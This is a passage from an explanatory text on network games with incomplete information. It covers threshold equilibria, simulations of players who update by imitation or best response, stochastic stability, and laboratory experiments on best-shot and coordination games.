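Players may believe that degrees are correlated even if every link forms independently. Chaudhuri, Jackson and colleagues (2023), in *Network Beliefs and Behavior with Peer Effects*, consider players who do not know how dense their network is. Suppose there are 11 players and every pair is linked with the same probability, which is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.4. A player with 1 link thinks the network is probably sparse and expects a neighbour to have 3.0 links. A player with 5 links thinks it is probably dense and expects a neighbour to have 4.4. Each also expects the neighbours to reason in the same way from their own links.

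The effect on behaviour depends on the game. Chaudhuri and colleagues use an effort game in which the best reply, in a simple case, is 1 + λ × (the neighbours' expected total effort). Actions are complements if λ is positive and substitutes if it is negative. Suppose that, overall, a neighbour is equally likely to have 2 or 4 links. The table compares a population with independent degrees to one in which each neighbour has the same degree as the player with probability 0.8.

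| Game | Neighbours' degrees | Effort with 2 links | Effort with 4 links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complements (λ = 0.1) | independent | 1.29 | 1.57 |
| Complements (λ = 0.1) | linked | 1.27 | 1.62 |
| Substitutes (λ = −0.1) | independent | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| Substitutes (λ = −0.1) | linked | 0.84 | 0.71 |

With complements, well-connected players expect active neighbours and do more, which widens the gap in effort between them and poorly connected players. Chaudhuri and colleagues prove a general version, in which players below some cutoff degree do less than they would if everyone held the same beliefs about their neighbours, and players above it do more. They suggest that publishing figures on how connected people are would narrow these differences without changing the network. With substitutes, well-connected players expect neighbours who do little, which partly offsets their own reason to do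 little. In one of the paper's examples, this effect is strong enough that effort no longer consistently rises or falls with degree.

Chaudhuri and colleagues also show that degree alone determines behaviour if players see only their own links and consider two networks equally likely whenever they differ only in who occupies which position. If players know, for example, that one person is usually at the centre, two players with the same degree may have good reason to act differently when only one of them is linked to that person.

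*Graphon games* (2018) replaces degree with a richer description of a player's position, a type between 0 and 1. A function called the graphon gives the probability that players of any two types are linked. Players know their own type but not the network that forms. For payoffs like those in the effort game, the symmetric Bayes-Nash equilibria are exactly the equilibria of a simpler game on the graphon.

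### When players know their neighbours' degrees

A researcher choosing software may know how many coauthors they have and also how many each of those coauthors has. Galeotti and colleagues show that this extra knowledge can break the threshold pattern even when degrees are independent. In their example, players have 1 or 2 links and the payoffs are as follows.

| Cooperating neighbours | Payoff from cooperating | Payoff from not cooperating | Gain from cooperating |
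|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.75 | 2.25 |

This game of complements has an equilibrium in which two players who are linked only to each other cooperate and everybody else does not. Each member of such a pair gets 1 and would get 0.5 by stopping. A player with 1 link whose neighbour has 2 links expects that neighbour not to cooperate, so cooperating would give −1 instead of 0. A player with 2 links is in the same situation, because none of their neighbours can belong to a cooperating pair.

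If half the players have 1 link and half have 2, a neighbour has 1 link with probability 1/3. A third of the players with 1 link are therefore in isolated pairs and cooperate, while none of the players with 2 links do. This could not happen if players knew only their own degree. If all players with 1 link cooperated and the others did not, a player with 1 link would lose 0.5 on average by cooperating, and a player with 2 links would gain about 0.03, so both groups would want to switch.

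The members of an isolated pair know everything that matters to them, much like players with complete information, so they can coordinate on their own. Galeotti and colleagues note that similar examples exist for substitutes, and that as players learn the degrees of more distant players, the model approaches one in which they know how all the degrees in the network are arranged.

By Proposition 10, if degrees are independent and Property A holds, there is still a symmetric equilibrium that is monotone, but in a ranking of players that also depends on their neighbours' degrees. With complements, player i ranks above player j if i has at least as many neighbours as j and, when each player's neighbours are listed from most to least connected, each of j's neighbours has no more links than i's neighbour in the same position. A player whose neighbours have 5, 2 and 1 links ranks above a player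 whose neighbours have 4 and 2. But a player with one neighbour who has 9 links and a player with three neighbours who have 2 links each are not ranked, so the proposition does not determine which of them cooperates more.

With substitutes, a higher rank requires more neighbours with fewer links, because they are more likely to provide the good. In a monotone equilibrium, cooperation rises with rank under complements and falls with it under substitutes, and the average cooperation of players with the same degree changes with degree in the same way. In the example above, everybody cooperating and nobody cooperating are both monotone equilibria. Proposition 10 does not exclude the equilibrium with isolated pairs or give a reason to expect players to avoid it.

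A player's knowledge also matters less if others lack it. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe networks in which some players can work out the whole network and others cannot. Players who know the network still behave differently than they would under complete information, because they must allow for what the others do not know.

### When the worst neighbour or the average neighbour matters

Whether vaccination satisfies Property A depends on how neighbours' vaccinations protect a player. In the best-shot game, one vaccinated neighbour protects a player as well as their own vaccination would. Feri and Pin instead assume that an unvaccinated player is safe only if every neighbour is vaccinated. An extra neighbour who chooses 0 (no vaccine) then harms that player, so Property A fails.

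Vaccination again gives 1 − c for certain, and a player with d links who refuses it expects q^d, the chance that all d neighbours are vaccinated. In the population where half the players have 2 links and half have 10, with c = 0.4, suppose that only those with 10 links get vaccinated, so that q is 5/6. A player with 2 links is safe without the vaccine with probability (5/6)² = 0.69, which is more than the 0.6 from vaccination, so they refuse it. For a player with 10 links the probability is only 0.16, so they get vaccinated. In the best-shot game with the same numbers, only the players with 2 links cooperate, so the pattern across degrees is reversed even though both are games of substitutes. Feri and Pin's assumption seems closer to how people catch infections.

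In other situations, payoffs depend on the share of neighbours who cooperate. Suppose cooperating gives f(share) − c and not cooperating gives 0, where f rises with the share. Under independence, the expected share is q whatever a player's degree, but the share varies more for players with fewer neighbours. A player with one neighbour always faces a share of 0 or 1, while a player with many neighbours usually faces a share close to q. The table gives the average value of f when q is 0.5.

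| Neighbours | f = square root of the share | f = square of the share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.31 |

The square root is concave, so the first cooperating neighbours matter most. Variation in the share of neighbours who cooperate then lowers the average benefit. This share varies less for players with more neighbours, so they gain more from cooperating. The square is convex, so cooperating brings a large benefit only when nearly all neighbours cooperate. The chance that all of them do is 1 in 2 for a player with one neighbour and 1 in 16 for a player with four.

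These differences can reverse who cooperates. Suppose 80 per cent of players have 1 link and 20 per cent have 4. A neighbour is then equally likely to have 1 link or 4. If f is the square root and c = 0.6, there is an equilibrium in which only the players with 4 links cooperate. If f is the square and c = 0.4, there is an equilibrium in which only the players with 1 link cooperate, although this is a game of complements. If f is a straight line, degree makes no difference.

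Feri and Pin show that the curvature rule for averages also holds with substitutes. Cooperation falls with degree if the gain from cooperating is a convex function of the average, and rises if it is concave. Their results for independent degrees show how cooperation changes as degree rises, as follows.

| What matters to a player | Substitutes | Complements |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cooperating neighbours | cooperation falls | cooperation rises |
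| Whether at least one neighbour cooperates | cooperation falls | cooperation rises |
| Whether all neighbours cooperate | cooperation rises | cooperation falls |
| Share of neighbours who cooperate | depends on curvature | depends on curvature |

Equilibria in which everyone acts alike may also exist. In both examples with shares, everyone cooperating and nobody cooperating are equilibria. Feri and Pin argue that such equilibria disappear if players sometimes make mistakes, but this seems too strong when there are only two actions. If nobody intends to cooperate but one player in a hundred does by accident, cooperating still takes 0.4 off a player's payoff and adds almost nothing to it, so nobody has a reason to change.

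So a researcher who finds that people with more contacts are more likely to get vaccinated cannot conclude that they are following one another's example. Feri and Pin warn that a policymaker who misreads the incentives this way could adopt a policy that backfires.

### Uncertainty about something other than the network

Players may instead know the network but be unsure about the payoffs. *Network Games with Incomplete Information* (Martí and Zenou, 2015) studies a game of complements in which players only partly know how rewarding effort is, or how strongly they affect one another. Each player receives a signal that is correlated with the others' signals, and uses it to guess what they have learned. The game has a unique Bayes-Nash equilibrium.

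In this equilibrium, a player's effort is a weighted combination of several Katz–Bonacich centralities. Each centrality counts all chains of links starting from a player, giving less weight to longer ones. It equals 1 plus a discount factor times the sum of the neighbours' centralities. On a lane of four households with a discount factor of 0.2, the middle households have a centrality of 1.58 and the end households 1.32. Two players with the same degree can have different centralities, so degree alone no longer predicts effort.

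*Learning and Selfconfirming Equilibria in Network Games* (2018) allows for players who know even less. They know only upper and lower bounds on how strongly others affect them, and the effects may be positive or negative. In a selfconfirming equilibrium, players' beliefs can be wrong, as long as nothing they observe contradicts them.

In *Network Heterogeneity and Value of Information*, Murayama (2026) studies players who are uncertain about a common state, such as the true value of an asset. Each player wants an action close to the state and to the actions of particular neighbours, and sees a private signal and a public one. Players weight the public signal in proportion to their Katz–Bonacich centrality, because a signal that everyone sees helps them match each other's actions.

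In Murayama's main example, two colleagues care mostly about matching each other, with weight 0.95, and a newcomer cares a little about matching one of them, with weight 0.2. Suppose the public signal provides only 5 per cent of the total precision of a player's two signals. A player who cared only about the state would give it a weight of 0.05. The newcomer gives it 0.15 and each colleague gives it 0.51, so the colleagues' actions follow its errors closely.

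The public signal cuts each colleague's expected loss from 1.95 to 0.71, measured in units of the private signal's variance. It raises the newcomer's loss from 1.20 to 1.61, because the colleague whom the newcomer wants to match becomes erratic. With seven or more such newcomers, the public signal makes the group as a whole worse off. A player's effect on others thus depends both on their own centrality and on how many people try to match them.

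Murayama finds that a newcomer can lose in this way only if private signals provide more than about 81 per cent of the precision. Nobody loses if all players put the same total weight on matching others. If the newcomer holds the second signal and can choose whether to publish it, then with the same numbers the newcomer would keep it private, although the three players together would gain from its release.

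## Simulations: which equilibria players reach by adjusting

In the threshold equilibrium, each player acts once, before finding out who their neighbours are. But people who live next to each other for years can watch what their neighbours do and change their own behaviour. Cimini and colleagues simulated players who adjust in this way in the best-shot and coordination games, to see whether they settle into an equilibrium and whether degree then determines who cooperates.

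### Two ways of adjusting

Each simulation runs on a fixed network, with the cost of cooperation c set to 1/2, and starts with a random half of the players cooperating. In every round all players collect their payoffs, and then a tenth of them reconsider their action. Most of the networks have 10,000 players, and the results are averages over 20 runs.

Under imitation updating, a player picks one neighbour at random and compares their own payoff from the last round with the neighbour's. If the neighbour's was higher, the player copies the neighbour's action with a probability proportional to the difference. Under best-response updating, a player picks the action that would give the highest payoff if all the neighbours repeated their last actions. Only a tenth of the players reconsider at a time because a best-shot population that reconsiders all at once can switch back and forth for ever.

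Cimini and colleagues used random networks, where most players have close to the average number of links, and scale-free networks, where the share of players with d links is proportional to d^(−2.5) and every player has at least 3 links. In the scale-free networks, more than a third of the players have only 3 links, while a few hubs in a network of 10,000 have close to 100.

Best-response updating can stop only at a Nash equilibrium, because at any other point some player would want to switch. Imitation can stop at a point that is not an equilibrium, because once all players do the same thing, there is nobody different to copy, even if some of them would gain by switching.

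### Best-shot game: imitators all stop buying

Under imitation, cooperation died out on both kinds of network. A household that buys a ladder earns 1 − c, while any neighbour who doesn't buy can borrow it and earns 1. Buyers therefore sometimes copy borrowers, but never the reverse. Each switch removes a ladder until none is left and everybody earns 0. This is not an equilibrium, since any household would gain 1/2 by buying.

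*Evolutionary network games* (Cimini, 2014) works out how fast this happens with a mean-field approximation. If half the players cooperate at the start, the share still cooperating after t rounds is 1/(1 + e^(0.05t)). That is 27 per cent after 20 rounds, 8 per cent after 50 and under 1 per cent after 100. The simulations followed this curve closely on both random and scale-free networks.

Imitators still do not reach an equilibrium if they sometimes copy a neighbour who earned less, with probability ε. A buyer who meets a borrower still switches with probability c, and a borrower who meets a buyer now switches with probability ε. If ε is below c, everybody ends up not buying, and if ε is above c, everybody ends up buying.

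Copying successful neighbours fails here because the neighbour's action suited the neighbour's position, next to somebody with a ladder, but doesn't suit the player who copies it. Cimini thinks the rule suits biology better, where payoffs stand for the number of offspring. A cooperator surrounded by defectors would die out and a defector's offspring would take its place, whether or not this was good for the group.

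### Best-shot game: best response leads to partial cooperation

Players who best-reply always reached a Nash equilibrium, and in every run some players cooperated and others did not. Cimini derives the share of cooperators, ρ, as follows. A player who reconsiders will buy a ladder only if no neighbour has one. With d neighbours, the chance of this is (1 − ρ)^d. Averaging over the degrees in a random network with m links per player gives e^(−mρ). The population is at rest when the share of players who would choose to buy equals the share who own a ladder:

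ρ = e^(−mρ)

The solution is about 0.30 when players have 4 links on average, 0.19 when they have 9 and 0.11 when they have 20. It does not depend on the cost or on how many players cooperated at the start.

The simulations came close to this formula. Cimini and colleagues report a simulated share slightly below it, while Cimini's own paper reports one slightly above. The higher figure is more plausible, because a finer calculation by Cimini that follows each degree separately gives 21 per cent instead of 19 for an average of 9 links.

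In the finer calculation, q is the chance that a neighbour cooperates. A share (1 − q)^d of the players with d links have no cooperating neighbour, and only these players buy. With 9 links on average, q is 0.17. The table compares this result with the threshold equilibrium for the same network with c = 1/2.

| Links | Share of players | Cooperate in the threshold equilibrium | Cooperate after best-response updating |
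|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5% | 100% | 56% |
| 5 | 6.1% | 100% | 39% |
| 6 | 9.1% | 89% | 32% |
| 7 | 11.7% | 0 | 26% |
| 9 | 13.2% | 0 | 18% |
| 12 | 7.3% | 0 | 10% |

Cooperation falls with degree in both columns, but it drops sharply only in the threshold equilibrium. The simulations also showed a gradual decline. A player with 12 links occasionally has 12 neighbours who all free-ride and then has to buy a ladder, while a player with 3 links may have a neighbour with a ladder and can stop buying one.

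The total share of cooperators also matches in this example, at about 20 per cent of the population, but only because c is 1/2. The threshold equilibrium on this network has 37 per cent cooperating if c is 0.1 and 5 per cent if c is 0.9. Best-response updating gives about a fifth in both cases, because a player who can see whether any neighbour has a ladder doesn't need to weigh the cost against the risk that none does. The two also match less closely as networks get denser. At 20 links on average and c = 1/2, the threshold equilibrium has 8 per cent cooperating, against 11 per cent from the formula. Cimini and colleagues likewise found that the two agreed only when players had few links.

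More players cooperated on scale-free networks than on random networks with the same number of links, because more players on scale-free networks have few neighbours to rely on. The chance that a neighbour cooperates was about the same on both. Hubs rarely cooperate, so their exact number of links makes little difference to the other players.

Cimini and colleagues also varied whether well-connected players link to one another. Under best response, cooperation was highest when players with few links were attached to hubs, because the hubs free-ride and the players attached to them must contribute themselves. It was lowest when players with few links were attached to each other and could share contributions. Imitators stopped cooperating at the same speed on every network.

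### Regret after the network is known

A threshold strategy is best only on average, so some players who follow it regret their choice once the links are fixed. The simulated players can see what their neighbours do and correct such choices.

In the random network with 9 links per player and c = 1/2, each neighbour cooperates, meaning buys a ladder, with probability 0.109 in the threshold equilibrium. A player with 7 links who relies on neighbours has a 45 per cent chance that none of them bought one. Across all degrees, 26 per cent of players have no ladder within reach and would want to buy one, while another 8.5 per cent bought a ladder although a neighbour also did. Roughly a third of players would therefore change their action if they could.

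The same happens in the coordination game. In the earlier population of players with 2 and 4 links, where α is 0.3 and c is 0.5, there is an equilibrium in which only those with 4 links cooperate. Each neighbour then cooperates with probability 1/2, and a cooperator needs at least two cooperating neighbours to benefit. With 4 neighbours, the chance of having fewer than two is 5/16, so nearly a third of the cooperators get a negative payoff.

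Cimini and colleagues tried to steer simulated players into the threshold pattern of the best-shot game. They fixed all players below the threshold degree at cooperating and all players above it at not cooperating, and let only those at the threshold choose best replies. No run reached a Nash equilibrium. The players at the threshold soon had no reason to change their actions, but some of the fixed players would have gained by switching.

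This result was almost inevitable. No two cooperators are linked in a best-shot equilibrium, but in a random network of 10,000 players with 9 links each on average, about 135 links join two players who both have 5 links or fewer, and all of those players would have been fixed at cooperating. The test therefore does not count against the threshold equilibrium as a prediction for people who have to choose before they meet their neighbours. It does show that the pattern won't last if the same people stay linked and can revise their choices.

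In this example, best-response updating raises the average payoff from 0.64 in the threshold equilibrium to about 0.9, because everybody ends up with access to a ladder and only about a fifth have bought one. The average would be 0.5 if everybody bought, and players who imitate others end up with 0. After best-response updating, well-connected players still earn more on average, as they do in the threshold equilibrium, because fewer of them have to buy.

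### Mistakes and the equilibria that survive them

Best-response updating narrows the possible number of cooperators but does not select a single equilibrium. Whenever a simulation reached an equilibrium, Cimini and colleagues switched a randomly chosen player's action and let play continue, which took the simulation through many different equilibria. Boncinelli and Pin (2012) show in *Stochastic stability in best shot network games* that the very long-run outcome depends on which mistakes players make.

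*Stochastic Stability in the Best Shot Game* (Boncinelli and Pin, 2010), an earlier version of the paper, gives the example of five commuters who give lifts only to friends. Ann and Eve are each friends with Bob, Cindy and Dan, and there are no other friendships among the five. In one equilibrium, Ann and Eve drive and the others ride with them. In the other, Bob, Cindy and Dan drive, which puts three cars on the road instead of two.

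Suppose the only thing that can go wrong is that a driver's car breaks down. If Ann's car fails, her three friends still get a lift from Eve and don't start driving, so Ann waits at home until her car is repaired. The three friends start driving only if Eve's car fails too. The commuters leave the equilibrium with three drivers only if all three cars fail. If each car fails on one morning in a hundred, Ann's and Eve's cars both fail once in 10,000 mornings, and the three friends' cars all fail once in a million. Over many years, the commuters will therefore spend most of their time in the equilibrium with three drivers.

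Boncinelli and Pin prove that on every network, when the only mistake players make is to stop contributing, the equilibria that last are exactly those with the most contributors. In one of their examples, a network of 20 players with four links each has 132 equilibria. The one that lasts is the only one with 8 contributors, while 17 others have 5 contributors and one has 4.

The opposite mistake, in which a free-rider contributes by accident, does not favour any equilibrium. One such mistake is enough to start a move towards any other equilibrium, so all of them are equally robust in this sense. The same is true if both mistakes happen and accidental contributions are at least as likely as accidental stops. Equilibria with the most contributors are selected again only if accidental contributions are far rarer than accidental stops. If a contributor stops with probability ε and a free-rider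 starts with probability ε^r, an r at least as large as the highest degree in the network is enough. Among the five commuters, any r above 2 is enough.

Ladders break more often than households buy one by accident, so this theory favours the equilibria with the most ladders, which cost the most in total. On the stars, Bramoullé and Kranton's stability condition for divisible contributions also favoured the equilibria with the most contributors.

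The simulations reached equilibria with similar levels of cooperation, which is easy to reconcile with Boncinelli and Pin's results. Switching a random player's action produces both kinds of mistake, so it rules out no equilibrium, and most equilibria have an intermediate number of contributors. Of the 132 equilibria in their example, 113 have 6 or 7 contributors. An equilibrium with very few or very many contributors may be the one that survives as mistakes become extremely rare, but players could take an extremely long time to reach it.

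### Coordination game: a critical benefit

Imitation works much better in the coordination game, where a cooperator gains α for each cooperating neighbour. If a share ρ of the population cooperates and players have m links on average, a typical cooperator earns α × m × ρ − c and a non-cooperator earns 0. When the first number is positive, players copy cooperators, ρ rises, and cooperating pays even more. When it is negative, cooperation unravels. What happens therefore depends on whether α is above or below a critical value,

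α_c = c/(m × ρ_0)

where ρ_0 is the share who cooperate at the start. With c = 1/2, half the players cooperating at first and 9 links on average, α_c is 0.11. If only a fifth cooperated at first, it would be 0.28.

On random networks, the simulations showed the abrupt change from nobody cooperating to everybody that this calculation implies. The change came at a slightly lower α than the formula gives, and the gap closed as players had more links. When players have few links on average, the network splits into separate pieces. Players with no neighbours never change their action, and cooperation does not reach everyone however high α is.

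Even when everybody ends up cooperating, the result need not be an equilibrium. A player with d links gains from universal cooperation only if α × d is at least c. At α = 0.12, players with 4 links or fewer lose from it, and they make up 5.5 per cent of a random network with 9 links on average. Players who imitate others keep cooperating only because there are no defectors left to copy.

The population can also settle on a worse outcome than universal cooperation. With 9 links on average, universal cooperation gives a positive average payoff when α is above 0.056. At α = 0.08, players would earn 0.22 on average if everyone cooperated, but a population that starts with half cooperating is below the critical value and ends up earning 0.

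Best-response updating has roughly the same critical value on random networks. Players with too few links ever to gain enough now stop cooperating, and just above the critical value the simulations reached many equilibria with partial cooperation. In these equilibria, cooperation rose with degree, as Galeotti and colleagues predict. At the critical value, the rise was close to a single step in large networks, and the total number of cooperators was within the range that the threshold equilibrium allows. The totals agreed less well for other values of α and on scale-free networks.

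### How hubs sustain cooperation

On scale-free networks, cooperation rose gradually from none to full as α increased, and the rise began at a lower α in larger networks. A hub with 100 links, half of them to cooperators, earns 50α − 0.5 by cooperating, which is positive if α is above 0.01. In a network of a million players, hubs have up to 1,000 links, and the largest need α above only 0.001 if half their neighbours cooperate. A player with 3 links needs α above 0.33 if half its neighbours cooperate on average.

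Under imitation, players with few links copy the hubs even when this lowers their own payoff. If α is 0.1, for example, the hub earns 4.5, but a neighbour with 3 links who copies it earns −0.2 even if all three of its neighbours cooperate. This player may later meet someone who earns 0 and switch back. This is why Cimini and colleagues found final states with partial cooperation that were not Nash equilibria. These states disappeared only when α reached 1/6, the level at which players with 3 links begin to gain from universal cooperation.

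Under best response, play comes to rest in the mean-field approximation when a player with d links cooperates if α × d × q is above c, where q is the share of neighbours who cooperate. The same condition defines a threshold equilibrium in the coordination game, so partial cooperation by hubs is also an equilibrium in the 2010 theory. The simulations show that players reach this equilibrium when half of them cooperate at the start.

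With c = 1/2, α = 0.05 and an extremely large scale-free network of the kind that Cimini and colleagues used, there is an equilibrium in which only players with at least 40 links cooperate. They are 1.6 per cent of the population but 25 per cent of all neighbours, so a player with 40 links expects about 10 cooperating neighbours, which just covers the cost c. In such a network some cooperation can survive at any positive α. Smaller networks lack the largest hubs, so cooperation is harder to sustain. With a million players, only those with at least 64 links cooperate, and with 10,000 players this kind of equilibrium exists only if α is about 0.10 or higher.

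Links between hubs make the change more gradual still. The hubs can sustain cooperation among themselves at a low α, while players with few links, now linked to each other, need a higher α than before. When hubs link to players with few links instead, the two groups depend on one another and the change becomes sharper.

Hubs also reduce the number of equilibria players could end up in. Xia, McAvoy and Su (2025), in *Behavioral alignment in social networks*, counted every equilibrium on networks of 30 players with four links on average, in games where players want to match most of their neighbours or to differ from most of them. Both games had fewer equilibria when degrees were more unequal, because most players follow the hubs or do the opposite. Tightly knit groups reduced the number when players wanted to match and raised it when players wanted to differ.

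### Prisoner's dilemma, snowdrift and stag hunt

In the prisoner's dilemma, players who best-reply all defect on any network, but players who imitate others may contribute. If contributing costs 0.4 and adds 1 to each neighbour's payoff, as in the earlier example, a hub that contributes and has 100 neighbours, half of them contributors, earns 49.6. A defector with 3 neighbours, 2 of them contributors, earns 2. If it compares payoffs, it will probably copy the hub, although contributing lowers its own payoff by 0.4.

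A defecting hub would earn even more at first, 50, and its neighbours would copy it too. But as they stopped contributing, the hub's payoff would fall towards 0, whereas a contributing hub gains as its neighbours copy it. Santos and Pacheco (2005) simulated imitators in the prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game and found far more cooperation on scale-free networks than on networks where everybody has the same number of links.

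The effect depends on players adding up payoffs over all their links. If they compared payoffs per neighbour, the contributing hub would have 0.50 and the defector 0.67, so nobody would copy the hub. The effect also depends on people copying those who earn more, which laboratory experiments can test.

The snowdrift game is closer to the best-shot game. Two drivers are stuck on either side of a snowdrift, and each would rather let the other shovel but would shovel if the other refused. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009), in *Evolutionary game theory*, give payoffs of 3 each if both cooperate and 0 if neither does, while a lone cooperator gets 1 and the other player gets 5. If a player adds up these payoffs over all neighbours, cooperating is the best reply when fewer than a third of the neighbours cooperate. A hub with 30 neighbours will cooperate if at most 9 of them do. In the best-shot game,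 it would stop cooperating as soon as one neighbour cooperated. The threshold result for the best-shot game does not hold for the snowdrift game, even though both are games of substitutes.

Mikkelsen and Bach (2016), in *Threshold games and cooperation on multiplayer graphs*, simulated groups in which nobody gets a reward unless at least a given number of members cooperate. Players moved towards whichever action had earned more among the people they met. Most network structures lowered cooperation compared with a population in which anyone can meet anyone, and the drop was larger when links were more local. Players on such networks behave as if they belonged to a much smaller population, in which chance more easily pushes the number of cooperators below what is needed.

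In a stag hunt, a type of coordination game, two hunters do best if both hunt stag, but one who hunts stag alone gets nothing and would have done better to hunt hare. The better equilibrium is therefore also the riskier one. *Effects of Network Characteristics on Reaching the Payoff-Dominant Equilibrium in Coordination Games* (Buskens and Snijders, 2015) simulates games with a better and a worse equilibrium on over 100,000 networks of 2 to 25 players. The network made little difference for most payoffs. Where it mattered, players reached the better equilibrium more often on denser networks and on networks organised around a few central players. Different behaviours were more likely to persist side by side on networks split into segments.

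The update rule matters here too. Raducha and San Miguel (2022), in *Coordination and equilibrium selection in games*, compared three rules in a game where players only want to match. Under each rule, players came to agree once they had enough links. The number of links needed depended on the size of the population when players always copied their most successful neighbour, but not when they best-replied. Roca and colleagues conclude from their review of such work that details of the update rule and of who meets whom can change the results qualitatively. A simulated level of cooperation is therefore evidence about people only if there is some reason to think that people adjust as the simulated players did.

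### Players with different preferences

In each of these simulations, either all players had an incentive to match their neighbours or all had an incentive to differ from them. Cao, Sánchez and Zhang (2026), in *Network games with heterogeneous players*, let every player have their own payoffs. They show that any such game with two actions is equivalent to one with three types of player: conformists, who do what most of their neighbours do; rebels, who do the opposite; and stubborn players, who never change.

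If no conformist is linked to a rebel, there is always an equilibrium in which no player randomises. If one is, there may be no such equilibrium. Suppose a rebel has three neighbours: one who always cooperates, one who never does, and a conformist with no other links. The first two cancel out, so the rebel does the opposite of the conformist. The conformist then switches to match the rebel, and the rebel switches away again, so the two keep switching indefinitely.

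Cao and colleagues prove that if the types are scattered at random over a large random network, there is almost surely no equilibrium. A single corner of the kind just described is enough to rule out an equilibrium for the whole network. With four links on average and equal numbers of conformists, rebels and each kind of stubborn player, a network of 10,000 should contain about one such corner. Other arrangements can have the same effect. Even without an equilibrium, most players might still settle down while a few keep switching.

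Larger swings can also occur. Cao and colleagues approximate the process with equations for the shares of conformists and rebels who choose each action. If there are few links between conformists and rebels, the conformists all settle on the same action. The shares can cycle only if there are more than 2 × √(C × R) such links, where C is the number of links among conformists and R the number among rebels. For example, if C and R are both 100, cycles require more than 200 links between the two types.

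They also apply the method to a prisoner's dilemma in which players care about others. Cooperating costs a player 1 for each neighbour and gives that neighbour 2. Players value a neighbour's payoff at a fraction of their own, which on its own would lead a player to cooperate if that fraction is above 1/2. Players also gain from acting like their friends and unlike their enemies. Suppose all of a player's neighbours are friends with a weight of 1, and the strength of this influence is 1/4, as in the simulations. The player then always cooperates when the fraction is above 0.625, never does when it is below 0.375, and in between cooperates only if enough neighbours do.

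Cao and colleagues simulated this game on friendship networks from 13 schools, where students had reported how much they cared about others and whom they liked and disliked. Only three schools had both conformists and rebels. In those three, reducing the game to the three types changed the cooperation rate by less than 5 per cent, and the equations gave a rate within 1 per cent of the reduced game's. The rate was roughly the combined share of conformists and stubborn cooperators. The students did not play the game, so these figures measure how well the approximations match the simulations, not how much the students would have cooperated.

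## Laboratory experiments with people

In a laboratory experiment, people make their own choices instead of following rules set by the researcher, as players do in a simulation. They earn money that depends on their own choices and their neighbours'. The most direct test of the 2010 model is *Experimental Games on Networks* (Charness, Feri and colleagues, 2014), in which 580 people in Innsbruck played the best-shot game or the coordination game. Some participants knew the whole network, and others knew only their own number of links.

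### Three networks of five people

Participants earned points, with 20 points worth one euro. In the best-shot game, players received 100 points if they or at least one neighbour cooperated, and cooperating cost 50. In the coordination game, players who did not cooperate received 50 points, and players who did received 33.33 for each cooperating neighbour. Cooperating therefore earned a player more only if at least two neighbours cooperated (66.67 points against 50 with two). In the notation used above, c is 0.5 and α is 1/3. The coordination game payoffs include 50 points that Charness and colleagues added so that nobody could lose money.

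In the first sessions, 240 people played in groups of five, in positions A to E, on one of three networks. In the densest, B, C and D are all linked to one another, A is linked only to B, and E only to D. The second network lacks the link between B and D, so the five positions form a line. The third lacks the link between C and D, so B has three neighbours (A, C and D) and D has two (B and E).

Each session had 40 paid rounds. In every round the computer drew a network and formed new groups of five from the same pool of ten people. Players with full information saw the network and their position in it. Players with limited information knew only their own degree and the probability p that the densest network had been drawn, which was 0.2 in some sessions and 0.8 in others. The other two networks were equally likely. After each round, these players learned which network they had been in and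 how many of their neighbours had cooperated.

### Best-shot game with limited information

The threshold theory predicts that players with 1 link cooperate and players with 3 do not. The prediction for players with 2 links depends on p. At p = 0.2, they have a two-thirds chance of having a neighbour with only 1 link, who cooperates. Relying on neighbours then earns 67 points on average, and cooperating earns 50. At p = 0.8, a player with 2 links is probably C in the densest network, where both neighbours have 3 links and free-ride. Relying on neighbours then earns only 33 points on average, even if other players with 2 links cooperate, so cooperating is better. Better-connected neighbours raise the threshold from 1 link to 2, as Proposition 5 of Galeotti and colleagues allows.

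| Links | Prediction, p = 0.2 | Cooperated, p = 0.2 | Prediction, p = 0.8 | Cooperated, p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cooperate | 95% | cooperate | 93% |
| 2 | do not cooperate | 28% | cooperate | 60% |
| 3 | do not cooperate | 1% | do not cooperate | 10% |

The middle row, for players with 2 links, is the most demanding part of the test. Almost any account of free-riding predicts that people with more neighbours will cooperate less. But these players had the same number of neighbours in both conditions, and only their beliefs about those neighbours differed. Their cooperation doubled, and at p = 0.8 it reached 78 per cent in the last ten rounds.

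Players with 2 links followed the prediction less closely than the others, and Charness and colleagues point out that these players also had less to lose from departing from it. If everyone else plays the equilibrium, a player with 2 links loses about 17 points on average by making the wrong choice, and a player with 1 or 3 links loses between 36 and 50. Mistakes of this kind make behaviour change gradually with the number of links, where the theory predicts a sharp step, much as differences in cost do in Jackson and Zenou's version.

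### Best-shot game with full information

With full information, each of the three networks has at least three equilibria in which nobody randomises. In some, only two players cooperate, for example B and E. Everybody then has access to the good, and the group earns 400 points in total. In others, three cooperate and the group earns 350.

Players nearly always went for the equilibrium in which A, C and E cooperate and B and D do not, although it is one of the more expensive ones. On average, 88 per cent of individual choices matched it. All five members of a group matched it in 37 per cent of cases during the first 20 rounds and 68 per cent during the last 20. Familiarity alone cannot explain this choice, since the equilibrium in which B and E cooperate also exists in all three networks.

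Charness and colleagues attribute the choice to safety. If B and E cooperate in the densest network and B stops, A, B and C are left with nothing. If A, C and E cooperate and one of them stops, the other four players are unaffected. The choice is also consistent with Boncinelli and Pin's finding that equilibria with the most contributors last when contributors are much more likely to stop by mistake than free-riders are to start.

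Position C fits least well. People at C cooperated only about two thirds of the time in the two networks where C has 2 links, but 94 per cent of the time in the third, where it has 1 link. People seem to have been less willing to cooperate when they had two neighbours who might have done so instead.

### Coordination game: the triangle that gave up

With full information, the only equilibrium on the line of five is for nobody to cooperate. A and E have one neighbour each, so they never gain by cooperating. B and D then have only one neighbour who might cooperate, so they don't cooperate either, which leaves C with no cooperating neighbours. The same reasoning applies to the third network. On these two networks, 96 per cent of choices matched this equilibrium.

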